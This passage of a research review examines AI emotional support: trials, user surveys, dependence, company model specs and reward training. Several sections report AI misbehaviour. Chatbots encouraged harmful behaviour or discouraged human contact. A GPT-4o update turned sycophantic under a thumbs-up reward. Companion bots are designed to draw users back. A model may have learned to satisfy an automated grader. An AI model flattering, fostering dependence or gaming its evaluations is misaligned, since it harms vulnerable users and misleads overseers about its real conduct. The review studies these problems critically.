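The third paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues), includes the trial as the last of its four studies. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could select both a chatbot and a person, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

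| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, first day → last day | Chose a person, first day → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

After a month of using ChatGPT, people assigned to have personal conversations with it were more willing to confide in it, and fewer chose to confide in a person. People who hadn't discussed anything personal with it were no more willing to confide in it. The group assigned to open-ended conversations shifted towards AI almost as much as the personal group, even though only about 10% of its conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. It may therefore not take many such conversations to change whom someone prefers to confide in.

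The starting figures are a problem, though, because 31.6% of the personal group chose AI before the trial had time to affect anyone, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, with over 300 people in each, random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap.

Dropout may explain it. The project enrolled 2,539 people and analysed fewer than half of them, mostly because the rest had missed surveys or daily tasks. People who dislike confiding in machines may have been more likely to quit if they had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues controlled for people's initial preference, but this only partly corrects for different kinds of people dropping out of different groups.

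They also found that participants were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had validated their feelings more often or expressed more affection or empathy. But participants who shared more of their problems were also more likely to choose AI, and people who share more problems naturally get more validation. These correlations are a poor reason to stop validating people, particularly since Li and Shih, who did assign validation at random, found that it didn't significantly increase people's wish to keep talking.

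### Five minutes with a stranger

Before the month-long trial, Shi and colleagues ran two experiments on a single conversation. They asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of preference, to exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

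People rated the AI more highly than the human listener only if they had wanted an AI. The AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference in ratings seems to come from what people expected or hoped for. The results of the many studies in which AI support beats human support may therefore depend on how many participants like the idea of confiding in an AI.

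Afterwards, the participants said whether they would talk to an AI or a human stranger the next time they had an important emotional experience. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% after five minutes with a stranger.

Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people want to use it again. In their data, though, the share of people who wanted an AI barely changed from about 68% among those who talked to one, while it fell from about 62% to 45.5% among those who talked to a stranger. Most of the gap between the groups therefore seems to have come from people finding a stranger better than they had feared.

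People who talked to a stranger also found them less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.2 points on a 7-point scale. Fear of being judged was one of the main reasons for choosing an AI, and five minutes with an ordinary person was enough to reduce it. However, people who had hoped for a human got less emotional support than they had expected. The experiments also excluded pairs in which one person dropped out or hardly wrote anything, which probably made the human listeners look better.

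This supports the connector role, in which the assistant directs the user to other people. A user may avoid telling a friend about the project for fear that the friend will think less of them. That fear may be mistaken, and the assistant can't correct it by being a pleasant substitute for the friend. It could say that people often expect more judgement than they get, and offer to help write the first message.

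Despite its problems, the month-long trial is better evidence that AI use changes preferences, because it tracked people for longer and "a person" could mean a sister or a therapist as well as a stranger. This broader meaning is probably also why so many more people in that trial preferred a human at the start. Neither study recorded whom people actually turned to later.

### Chatbots against other ways to spend the time

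Both large trials mostly compared one way of using an AI with another. Two smaller trials included people who weren't asked to talk to an AI about their feelings.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike. A trial of this size would probably miss a small effect, but the results don't support the stronger hopes or fears about companion apps.

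Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, report a much larger change, though in feelings about AI. In the summer of 2024, they asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes. Another 60 people carried on using technology as usual. Over five weeks, attachment to AI grew by 33 percentage points more in the first group, and the belief that AI is empathetic by 26 points more. (These figures compare how much the groups' average scores grew, so they don't mean that a third of people became attached.)

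One of the five suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI. People told to befriend an AI and then asked every week how attached they are to it can guess what the researchers are looking for. The team also asked about withdrawal, loss of control and other signs of dependence, but they don't highlight increases in these. The trial's most useful result may be that attachment can grow quickly when people try to form it, as some users of companion apps do.

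### Chatbots built as treatment

Trials of therapeutic chatbots look far more encouraging. The best known is the 2025 trial of Therabot by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College. Therabot is a language model trained on therapy conversations written by experts. The trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were on a waiting list.

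The Therabot group improved more, with effect sizes of about 0.8 to 0.9 for depression and anxiety. Established talking treatments have effects of about that size compared with a waiting list. The effects are also many times larger than any effect Kirk and colleagues could have missed.

The gains were still there after eight weeks, but users still had access to the chatbot, so the result doesn't show how they would manage without it. As Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Therabot's schedule was four weeks of daily use followed by four weeks of use on demand. For an assistant meant to provide scaffolding, the most important question is whether a user who feels better in week eight has learned to handle bad evenings alone or still opens the app on each of them.

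Other trials are also inconclusive. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support, which found significant improvements in depression and anxiety in the short term but not in the long term. Most of the trials followed participants for eight weeks or less, so the meta-analysis may have found no significant long-term improvement partly because it had little long-term data.

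### Why the results differ

Therapy chatbots may work while ordinary assistants don't, but the trials differ in too many other ways to establish this.

The comparison group in the Therabot trial was a waiting list. People on a waiting list may put off other steps because they know help is coming, and they miss out on the attention and hope that come with starting treatment. Kirk and colleagues compared one AI with another, so their trial would have found no difference if both had helped equally. In the relationship trial by Vowels and colleagues, the chatbot Amanda did only about as well as a page of writing prompts. Therabot's benefit might also have looked smaller in a comparison with a good workbook.

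Everyone in the Therabot trial had substantial symptoms or was at high risk, so they had a lot of room to improve. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the UK, most of whom wouldn't be depressed. A treatment could work well for the few who are and hardly change the average. People who sign up for a mental health trial are also likely to be looking for help, whereas many of Kirk's participants presumably took part for the £12 an hour.

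One possible explanation is technique. Therapy chatbots guide people through methods that therapists use, such as testing a gloomy thought against the evidence or planning one manageable activity. Kirk's steering vector changed how friendly the model was but gave it no particular method for helping. The researchers limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI, excluding models trained for therapy. This explanation is the most interesting for makers of assistants because they can change an assistant's technique.

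Two trials could disagree because they measured different outcomes. Treatment trials usually measure symptoms, and another meta-analysis that Quan and colleagues cite found that AI chatbots reduced symptoms without significantly improving overall wellbeing. But the difference in outcomes can't fully explain the disagreement, since Kirk's emotional health score included depression and anxiety.

In the meta-analysis of 32 trials, effects were larger when the chatbot personalised its replies, responded with empathy or talked to people for longer. But in Kirk's trial, memory and warmth made no difference to people's health. I give Kirk's result more weight for ordinary users because that trial assigned warmth and memory at random, whereas trials of more personalised chatbots may differ from the others in many ways. The meta-analysis's result could still hold for people in treatment, since a patient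 who feels understood may be more willing to do the exercises.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people with similar symptoms to an ordinary assistant or a therapeutic chatbot, and follow both groups after taking the chatbots away. Even then, the therapeutic chatbot would combine several strategies, as most therapies do. If its users improved more, researchers couldn't tell whether reappraisal, problem solving or the daily reminder had caused the difference.

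### Choosing a strategy day after day

The study by Quan and colleagues comes closest to testing the choice of strategy over time. Their chatbot, PAIR, estimates what the user is feeling, then selects a regulation strategy based on how strong the emotion is, how much control the user has over the event and when the event happened. Much the same rules did not predict better moods in the large diary studies.

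For two weeks, 19 people used PAIR whenever something happened. They completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each. Their mood was better after the guided conversations than before, and when they had started out anxious, they were also calmer. They rated the help more highly as the days went on, whereas in Kirk's trial people found emotional conversations less and less helpful. This could mean that choosing the strategy deliberately helps, but it could also mean that people willing to check in four times a day were already inclined to like PAIR.

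The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have been natural recovery. PAIR also applied its rules to everyone, so the study could not show whether the rules helped. If PAIR had picked a strategy at random in half of the sessions, even this small study would have given some evidence on whether matching the strategy to the situation is worthwhile.

The interviews are more informative than the mood ratings. People felt understood when PAIR asked about the circumstances and acknowledged their feelings, largely regardless of how accurately it had estimated their emotions. They followed its suggestions when these were practical and met their needs at that moment. An assistant that isn't sure whether a user is humiliated or angry can therefore still respond fairly well if it asks what happened.

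These trials also revealed problems that a single conversation could not have. PAIR sometimes repeated its advice or forgot a correction. If the user explains on Monday that their manager punishes people who complain, and on Thursday the assistant suggests asking the manager for a twenty-minute talk, the advice is worse than it was on the first night, before the user had explained this.

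## Surveys and accounts from users

Most people in the trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Surveys and online posts come from people who chose to use one, so they are better evidence of what users want but weaker evidence of how AI affects them.

These users often turned to AI to avoid burdening other people or being judged by them, and most said it helped. Lonelier people tended to use it more, and using it may make some of them lonelier. A few describe what looks like dependence, but the available questionnaires can't show how many.

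### Sparing other people

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 2026) read Reddit posts about AI and distress, then surveyed 202 US adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. All had recent mental health problems, and about half had had suicidal thoughts that year. Respondents could give more than one reason for turning to AI.

| Reason | Share |
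|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Fear of being judged or misunderstood | 53.0% |
| Having nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Professional help cost too much | 30.7% |
| Professional help wasn't available soon enough | 29.2% |
| The problem didn't seem serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Fear of what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

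Cost and access rank lower than one might expect, but 71.3% of the respondents were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Cost would probably rank higher among people without any care.

Some fears about professionals were practical. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could watch him if the participant went into hospital.

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found similar reasons on Reddit, where people valued AI because it was always available, anonymous and non-judgemental, and because they couldn't burden it. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven undergraduates in relationships. Those comfortable with closeness used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts and still talked to their partners. Those who avoided closeness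 used it to keep from opening up, and one called it "a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being". Seven interviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that how often students use ChatGPT may not show whether they are preparing for a conversation or avoiding it.

### What the AI suggested

In the survey of 202 people, 74.8% said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful, and 3.0% said they were harmful that often. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported as much benefit as other respondents, but more harm. They were more likely to say that an AI had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to people, or reinforced an unfounded belief (d = 0.57). They also relied on AI more (d = 0.47).

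In the whole sample, 54% had experienced at least one of those three harmful behaviours, compared with 90.5% of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year. People who used AI more often for support were no more likely to report any of these behaviours. Chatbots may respond worse to people in crisis, or a crisis may give chatbots more chances to say something harmful.

Participants in the study also reported what they did after these conversations. Most had seen an AI suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of those approved, but the suggestion had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. This is encouraging for the connector role, but the suggestion may not have caused the contact. An AI is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the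 user has just mentioned her, and people with a sister they can talk to are more likely to call her anyway.

Prompts to keep talking to the AI were correlated with more reliance on it (0.24) and with using it in place of people (0.19). Reliance was more strongly correlated with the AI acting like a therapist (0.33). These correlations control for people's distress and how often they used AI. They are consistent with Wang's experiment, in which the assistant that invited people back made them feel they needed it more.

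Varadarajan and colleagues asked users how important seven qualities were in an AI's support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked first, at 4.46 out of 5. Emotional warmth ranked last but still scored 3.99, so these users valued comfort too. They objected most strongly to sycophancy, at least when they noticed it. In Chi and colleagues' study, readers missed 40% of the replies that both experts agreed had taken the user's side.

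### How young adults want AI to help

Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 people in the US aged 18 to 25 with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each participant picked two of four situations: telling someone close about a mental health problem, handling a conflict, learning to deal with emotions, and getting professional care. They sorted cards to show what an AI should do and what other people should do.

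Participants wanted help preparing for conversations with other people. One had told an AI how a particular person usually reacted, then asked for wording that wouldn't upset that person and a way to leave the conversation if necessary. Others wanted something to show the other person, such as information that would make their own experience easier to recognise.

Liu and Ishfaq also identified three risks. An AI might treat very different relationships alike, discourage people from supporting each other in return, or leave the user with more of the work of maintaining a relationship.

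The study can't show that young adults want coaching more than comfort, because the researchers had largely settled the assistant's purpose before participants designed it. In the first situation, they described the person as having turned to AI "not to be comforted", and in the one about learning, they gave the aim as needing the AI less over time.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of preparation they wanted works. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks the main benefit was working out how to start. The user who lost a project might therefore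 get more from planning a first sentence to say to the manager than from planning a full speech.

### Why questionnaires may miss companionship

People may use AI for companionship more than they report. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Companionship was the main reason for using the app for 11.8% of them, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

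Lin and Hou cite this as evidence that students underestimate their emotional involvement with AI. But the participants weren't a student sample, and the figures measure different things. Someone who uses the app mainly for fun and once told a character about a bad day would count towards the 92.9% without having misreported anything. Role-play also counted, although acting out a romance between two characters isn't necessarily companionship.

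The 92.9% also doesn't fit with the paper's finding that 47.8% of people who hadn't named companionship as their main reason had such a conversation, unless the great majority of those who shared chats had named it. The safest conclusion is that asking people for their main reason misses a lot of occasional emotional use, at least on a companion app.

### Loneliness in both directions

The longest of these studies, Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26 to 30% of participants in each survey had recently used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions.

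People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse wasn't true.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the first link than for the second, which would make chatbots a cause of loneliness. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. That question may have detected real changes that the broader measure was too stable to detect, as Dunn suggests, or it may have been less reliable. The researchers accounted for events such as breakups and moves, but a slowly failing marriage could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses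 exploratory.

Other surveys suggest that why people use chatbots matters more than how much they use them. In the Character.AI study, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing overall, but people who used them mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, particularly if they confided a lot. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, so some of them were probably unhappy before they started.

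The results for older adults are more favourable. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with weaker human ties. But users who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier than other users. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot programme. This alone is weak evidence that the programme helped, because people may join when they are loneliest and might have become less lonely anyway.

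AI support could also have opposite effects on a person's loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a study that surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely later, but also more anxious about socialising, and that anxiety predicted greater loneliness.

In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) divided 1,090 AI users in China into five groups. The group that got the most emotional support and companionship from AI had by far the lowest wellbeing and the least support from other people. But this group also reported the least need for support, while the group that used AI least reported the most need. This is hard to believe and may mean that the groups differed partly in how they used the answer scales, so the wellbeing result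 deserves less weight.

### Whether it is dependence

Some researchers object to calling any of this addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that there is too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences or become unable to function. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) proposes using "dependence" only when people have lost some control over their use or their use harms their daily lives, so frequent use or strong affection alone would not qualify.

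Critics are right to question many of the figures on dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence" on a questionnaire. With a share that high, the questionnaire is probably counting a lot of ordinary reliance as dependence. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, some researchers also treat feeling "incomplete" without AI as a sign of a deep emotional bond, though plenty of people would feel that way about their phone.

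The term "attachment" has a similar problem, because in psychology it means more than fondness. An attached person tries to be close to someone, turns to them for comfort (a safe haven), and is more confident in the rest of life because of them (a secure base). The surveys show many people using AI as a safe haven, but contain much less evidence that it makes anyone more confident elsewhere.

Some users describe losing control of their chatbot use. In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the University of British Columbia reports on a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse, and found three main patterns: role play and fantasy, emotional attachment, and constant information-seeking. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot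 relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, based on early clinical observations.

Posts chosen because their writers mention addiction can't show how common addiction is, but they are good evidence that it can happen. Waiting for proof of serious harm before using the word "addiction" could leave people without help. One participant in the survey of 202 people used AI to organise their thoughts before therapy, found it hard to stop, and was upset about needing it. This experience comes closer to emotional dependence than a high score on a general questionnaire, even though the AI was also helping with the therapy.

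### Measuring help separately from need

In *Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)*, Briones-Llamoctanta, Pacheco-Cavero and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI helps people regulate their emotions, which a questionnaire about dependence doesn't show. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rate six statements about whether AI helps them identify, organise, understand, reinterpret or moderate their feelings. The researchers deliberately left out dependence, compulsive use and replacing other people with AI.

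The researchers tested the scale on 538 Peruvian adults, mostly in their late teens and twenties. Answers to its six items were so closely correlated that the scale seems to measure one general impression of being helped. It therefore can't show whether AI helped someone reinterpret an event or just calm down. The researchers had no other measure to check the scores against, and they warn that a high score isn't evidence that the help works.

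The 15 questions in the AI Attachment Scale instead cover emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for AI, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*. Giving both scales to the same people over several months would be more useful than using either alone. If scaffolding works, people should report a lot of help at first and then need the AI less. If they report just as much help every month and increasingly use AI in place of friends, the assistant is probably acting more like the soother.

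### Grief after an update

Some users grieve when a company changes a chatbot's personality overnight. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

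Over the following 30 days, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some of these were probably ordinary product complaints, but other users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

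People who post on these forums are probably unusually heavy users, and the posts can't show how long the distress lasted. Grief also doesn't prove that the bond was unhealthy, since people grieve for good friends. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can make people more resilient and doesn't regard it as a problem in itself, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

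### Who should decide

If GPT-5 was less sycophantic, the update may have been good for some of the people who mourned the old model. People disagree about whether a company should make that choice for them.

One side says that an adult who wants comfort should get it. People don't usually expect a friend to teach them coping skills every time they have a bad evening, and many users may have no one but AI to talk to. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told Fortune that a chatbot can't replace human relationships, "but it's not nothing". Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food.

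Only 16.3% of people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey said that AI was their only support. Many of the others had someone they could turn to but didn't want to bother. That worry may often be mistaken. The researchers cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good the helpers would feel about it. This may not apply in a crisis or an unsafe relationship. Still, an assistant that only comforts a user who is worried about bothering someone could leave them with no reason to find out whether that person would mind being asked.

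The argument is stronger for the 16.3%. About 70% of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and withholding comfort from them to encourage independence would be hard to defend. But people with suicidal thoughts also reported more harmful behaviour from AI, so their having nobody else is not a sufficient argument. It is also unclear how much a chatbot helps someone who is alone. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, university students' loneliness fell most when they interacted with another student, and a supportive chatbot reduced it no more than writing in a journal did. Nobody knows whether that holds for severely lonely people.

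Others argue that products can create the wants they satisfy. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that unlock new abilities for frequent users or seem to need a daily visit. If someone returns because a bot seems lonely, its maker shouldn't simply treat that as a preference to respect. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people also became more willing to confide in AI after a month of personal conversations with it.

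But a good therapist also makes people want to come back. Discounting what users want would require evidence that it works against their own goals, and the observational evidence on loneliness is too mixed to establish that for most people. These users also told researchers they valued honesty above warmth, which makes it hard to argue that AI has taught them to want flattery.

Users may want something else in the moment, though. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted an AI more when it approved of what they had done. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an assistant should follow the wishes people have when they are calm or when they are upset. A user might say on a Sunday afternoon that they want help talking to people, then want only sympathy at half past midnight on Tuesday. An assistant could ask about their goals on Sunday and remember the answer. On Tuesday it could still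 comfort them, and leaving out an invitation to return wouldn't be paternalistic, because they never asked for one.

Suicide risk is the hardest case. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources. But people with the most signs of risk had the weakest preference for giving resources or involving another person over continuing the conversation. They may have good reasons to fear what happens after they contact someone, as the participant caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease did. An assistant should still give crisis resources to a user who would prefer not to see them, but it can also ask what makes it hard to contact someone. For that participant, the first step might be to find somebody who could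 stay with the husband.

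## How training could teach an assistant to choose

Developers already influence how an assistant comforts people, whether or not they mean to. After a language model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers train it further by showing it good replies or scoring the replies it writes. The scores usually reflect how good a reply looks at the time.

Scores like these can teach a model to be kind, but they are much worse at teaching it when to comfort, reframe or plan, because the benefit of choosing well often appears only later. Several other methods could help, but no published work appears to have trained an assistant on how well upset users coped in the days after a conversation.

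### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The document says that Claude shouldn't foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

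This allows plenty of comfort, but it fits badly with the soother's invitation to come back "whenever it gets bad". Askell and colleagues also want people to leave conversations "feeling better off", which is harder to use as a target because people in Wang's experiment felt better after both coaching and reassurance. The document distinguishes short-term from long-term interests, but how people feel as they leave is much easier to measure than how they fare in the long term.

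The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told the assistant to acknowledge people's feelings in conversations about mental health, avoid unrealistic reassurance, and not pretend to know what they are going through. It also told the assistant to validate users' feelings without endorsing their beliefs, at least where a belief is ungrounded and might cause distress. In one example, a user hates a coworker for typing slowly. The approved reply is "That sounds frustrating, especially if it slows things down for you", which does not comment on the coworker's character.

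Some of that version's advice would have suited certain users badly. It recommended helping people feel heard "rather than focusing on 'fixing' the problem", which suits grief but not a user who has until Friday to appeal a decision. It also told the assistant never to change the conversation. That stops a model from backing away when someone mentions suicide, but taken literally, it would also rule out suggesting a familiar comedy to someone too upset to think.

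OpenAI has since replaced that text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. The two most relevant here are facilitating human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the first as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which resembles scaffolding. In the same summary, care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

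Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about cases where a user's immediate wishes and later judgement might differ. OpenAI doesn't want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. In the passage's example, the model can mention that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. If the user who lost a project wants to send their colleague a bitter message at half past midnight, the assistant could suggest rereading it in the morning, then help with the wording if they still want to send it.

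These are statements of intent. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. The passages on reliance and reflection also leave the choice of strategy open. A model could follow them faithfully and still fail to identify whether a user needs a plan or a way to accept a loss.

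### How OpenAI measures reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to distressed users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company defined emotional reliance and tested the change. The company considers reliance concerning when a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to what psychologists would call emotional dependence.

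The company wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and to good and bad replies, and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It then used the guides to train the model and to track its performance. The results for emotional reliance were:

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guide |
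| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous version of GPT-5 | 97% of replies followed the guide, up from 50% |

On the automated test, the share of bad replies fell from 50% to 3%, a much bigger improvement than the clinicians saw. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI also trained the model with the same guides that define a good score, so the model may have learned to score well with the automated grader. The clinicians were an imperfect standard too, agreeing with each other on 71 to 77% of replies across the sensitive topics.

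All three tests measure the model's replies, so they don't show that fewer users became dependent. An 80% fall in bad replies could reduce dependence a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much the replies matter compared with everything else that keeps a lonely person coming back.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the roughly 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that would be over a million people. The estimate depends on what people write. It might count someone who tells ChatGPT they prefer it to their friends, but would probably miss someone who opens it every bad evening and talks only about their manager.

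One of OpenAI's sample replies shows how hard it is to get this right. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers that it is there to add to what other people give them, then asks what makes talking to it easier. The question is useful because the answer may be a fear of being judged, which a friend could ease. But the reply also says "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". Wang's reassurance instructions included a similar promise, and people in that group felt more need for the AI afterward. The line may be harmless in a reply that otherwise encourages the user to turn to other people, but it is worth testing.

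Anthropic has published its own tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of how sycophantic it is. Sycophancy is closer to endorsement than to reliance, so a good score on the sycophancy tests wouldn't show that Claude avoids making people rely on it.

### Why rating single replies teaches the wrong lesson

A common way to train an assistant has four steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
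2. A person, or another model, picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer.
4. They train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

All of this ends before the user goes to bed, and the person choosing may never have been upset about anything in the message.

Wang's results can illustrate what gets lost. Suppose we compare a random person from the coaching group with a random person from the reassurance group. If scores in both groups are roughly normal and equally spread out, the gap between the two people averages d standard deviations. This gap has a standard deviation of √2 in the same units, because the variances of the two scores add. The chance that the coached person does better is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

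| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Chance that the coached person does better |
|---|---|---|
| Relief after the chat | 0.10 | 53% |
| Unaided recovery from the second setback | 0.54 | 65% |
| Perceived need for the AI (lower is better) | 0.97 | 75% |

This is only an illustration. Wang used short rating scales, so the scores can't be exactly normal, and no company is known to have trained a model on them. Still, relief barely separates the two styles, while unaided recovery and perceived need separate them quite well. A developer would need about 1,200 pairs of users to have even a 50% chance of telling relief's 53% win rate from a coin toss at the usual level of statistical significance, but only about 45 pairs for unaided recovery.

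Large companies have far more than 1,200 ratings, so they could detect even a tiny difference in relief, but there may be none, since Wang's difference wasn't statistically significant. If two styles bring equal relief, people will prefer one reply over another for some other reason, which could easily be that it agrees with them. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted an adviser more when it approved of what they had done, and untrained raters often overlook endorsement. A reward model trained on such ratings could inadvertently learn to give higher scores to replies that take the user's side.

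In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update had looked good in standard tests, and the users who tried it had seemed to like it.

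A developer that rewarded return visits would have the opposite problem, a strong signal in the wrong direction. By the same calculation, three times out of four a reassured person feels more need for the AI than a coached one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The commitment is worth having, but training on approval ratings could accidentally teach a model some of the same habits as rewarding return visits. Ratings can also mislead about how much users enjoy a model, since the early appeal of Kirk and colleagues' friendlier models partly wore off within a month.

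### Learning from labelled conversations

The most direct way to teach an assistant to choose a support strategy is to train it on many conversations in which people chose one. Siyang Liu and colleagues (2021) built the best-known collection, ESConv, for *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. They trained crowdworkers in basic helping skills, tested them, and paired those who passed with people who had a real problem, such as a breakup or a lost job. The supporters labelled each of their messages with one of eight strategies, including questions, reflecting feelings, suggestions, and "affirmation and reassurance". The people seeking support rated their distress before and after the conversation. The first release had 1,053 conversations.

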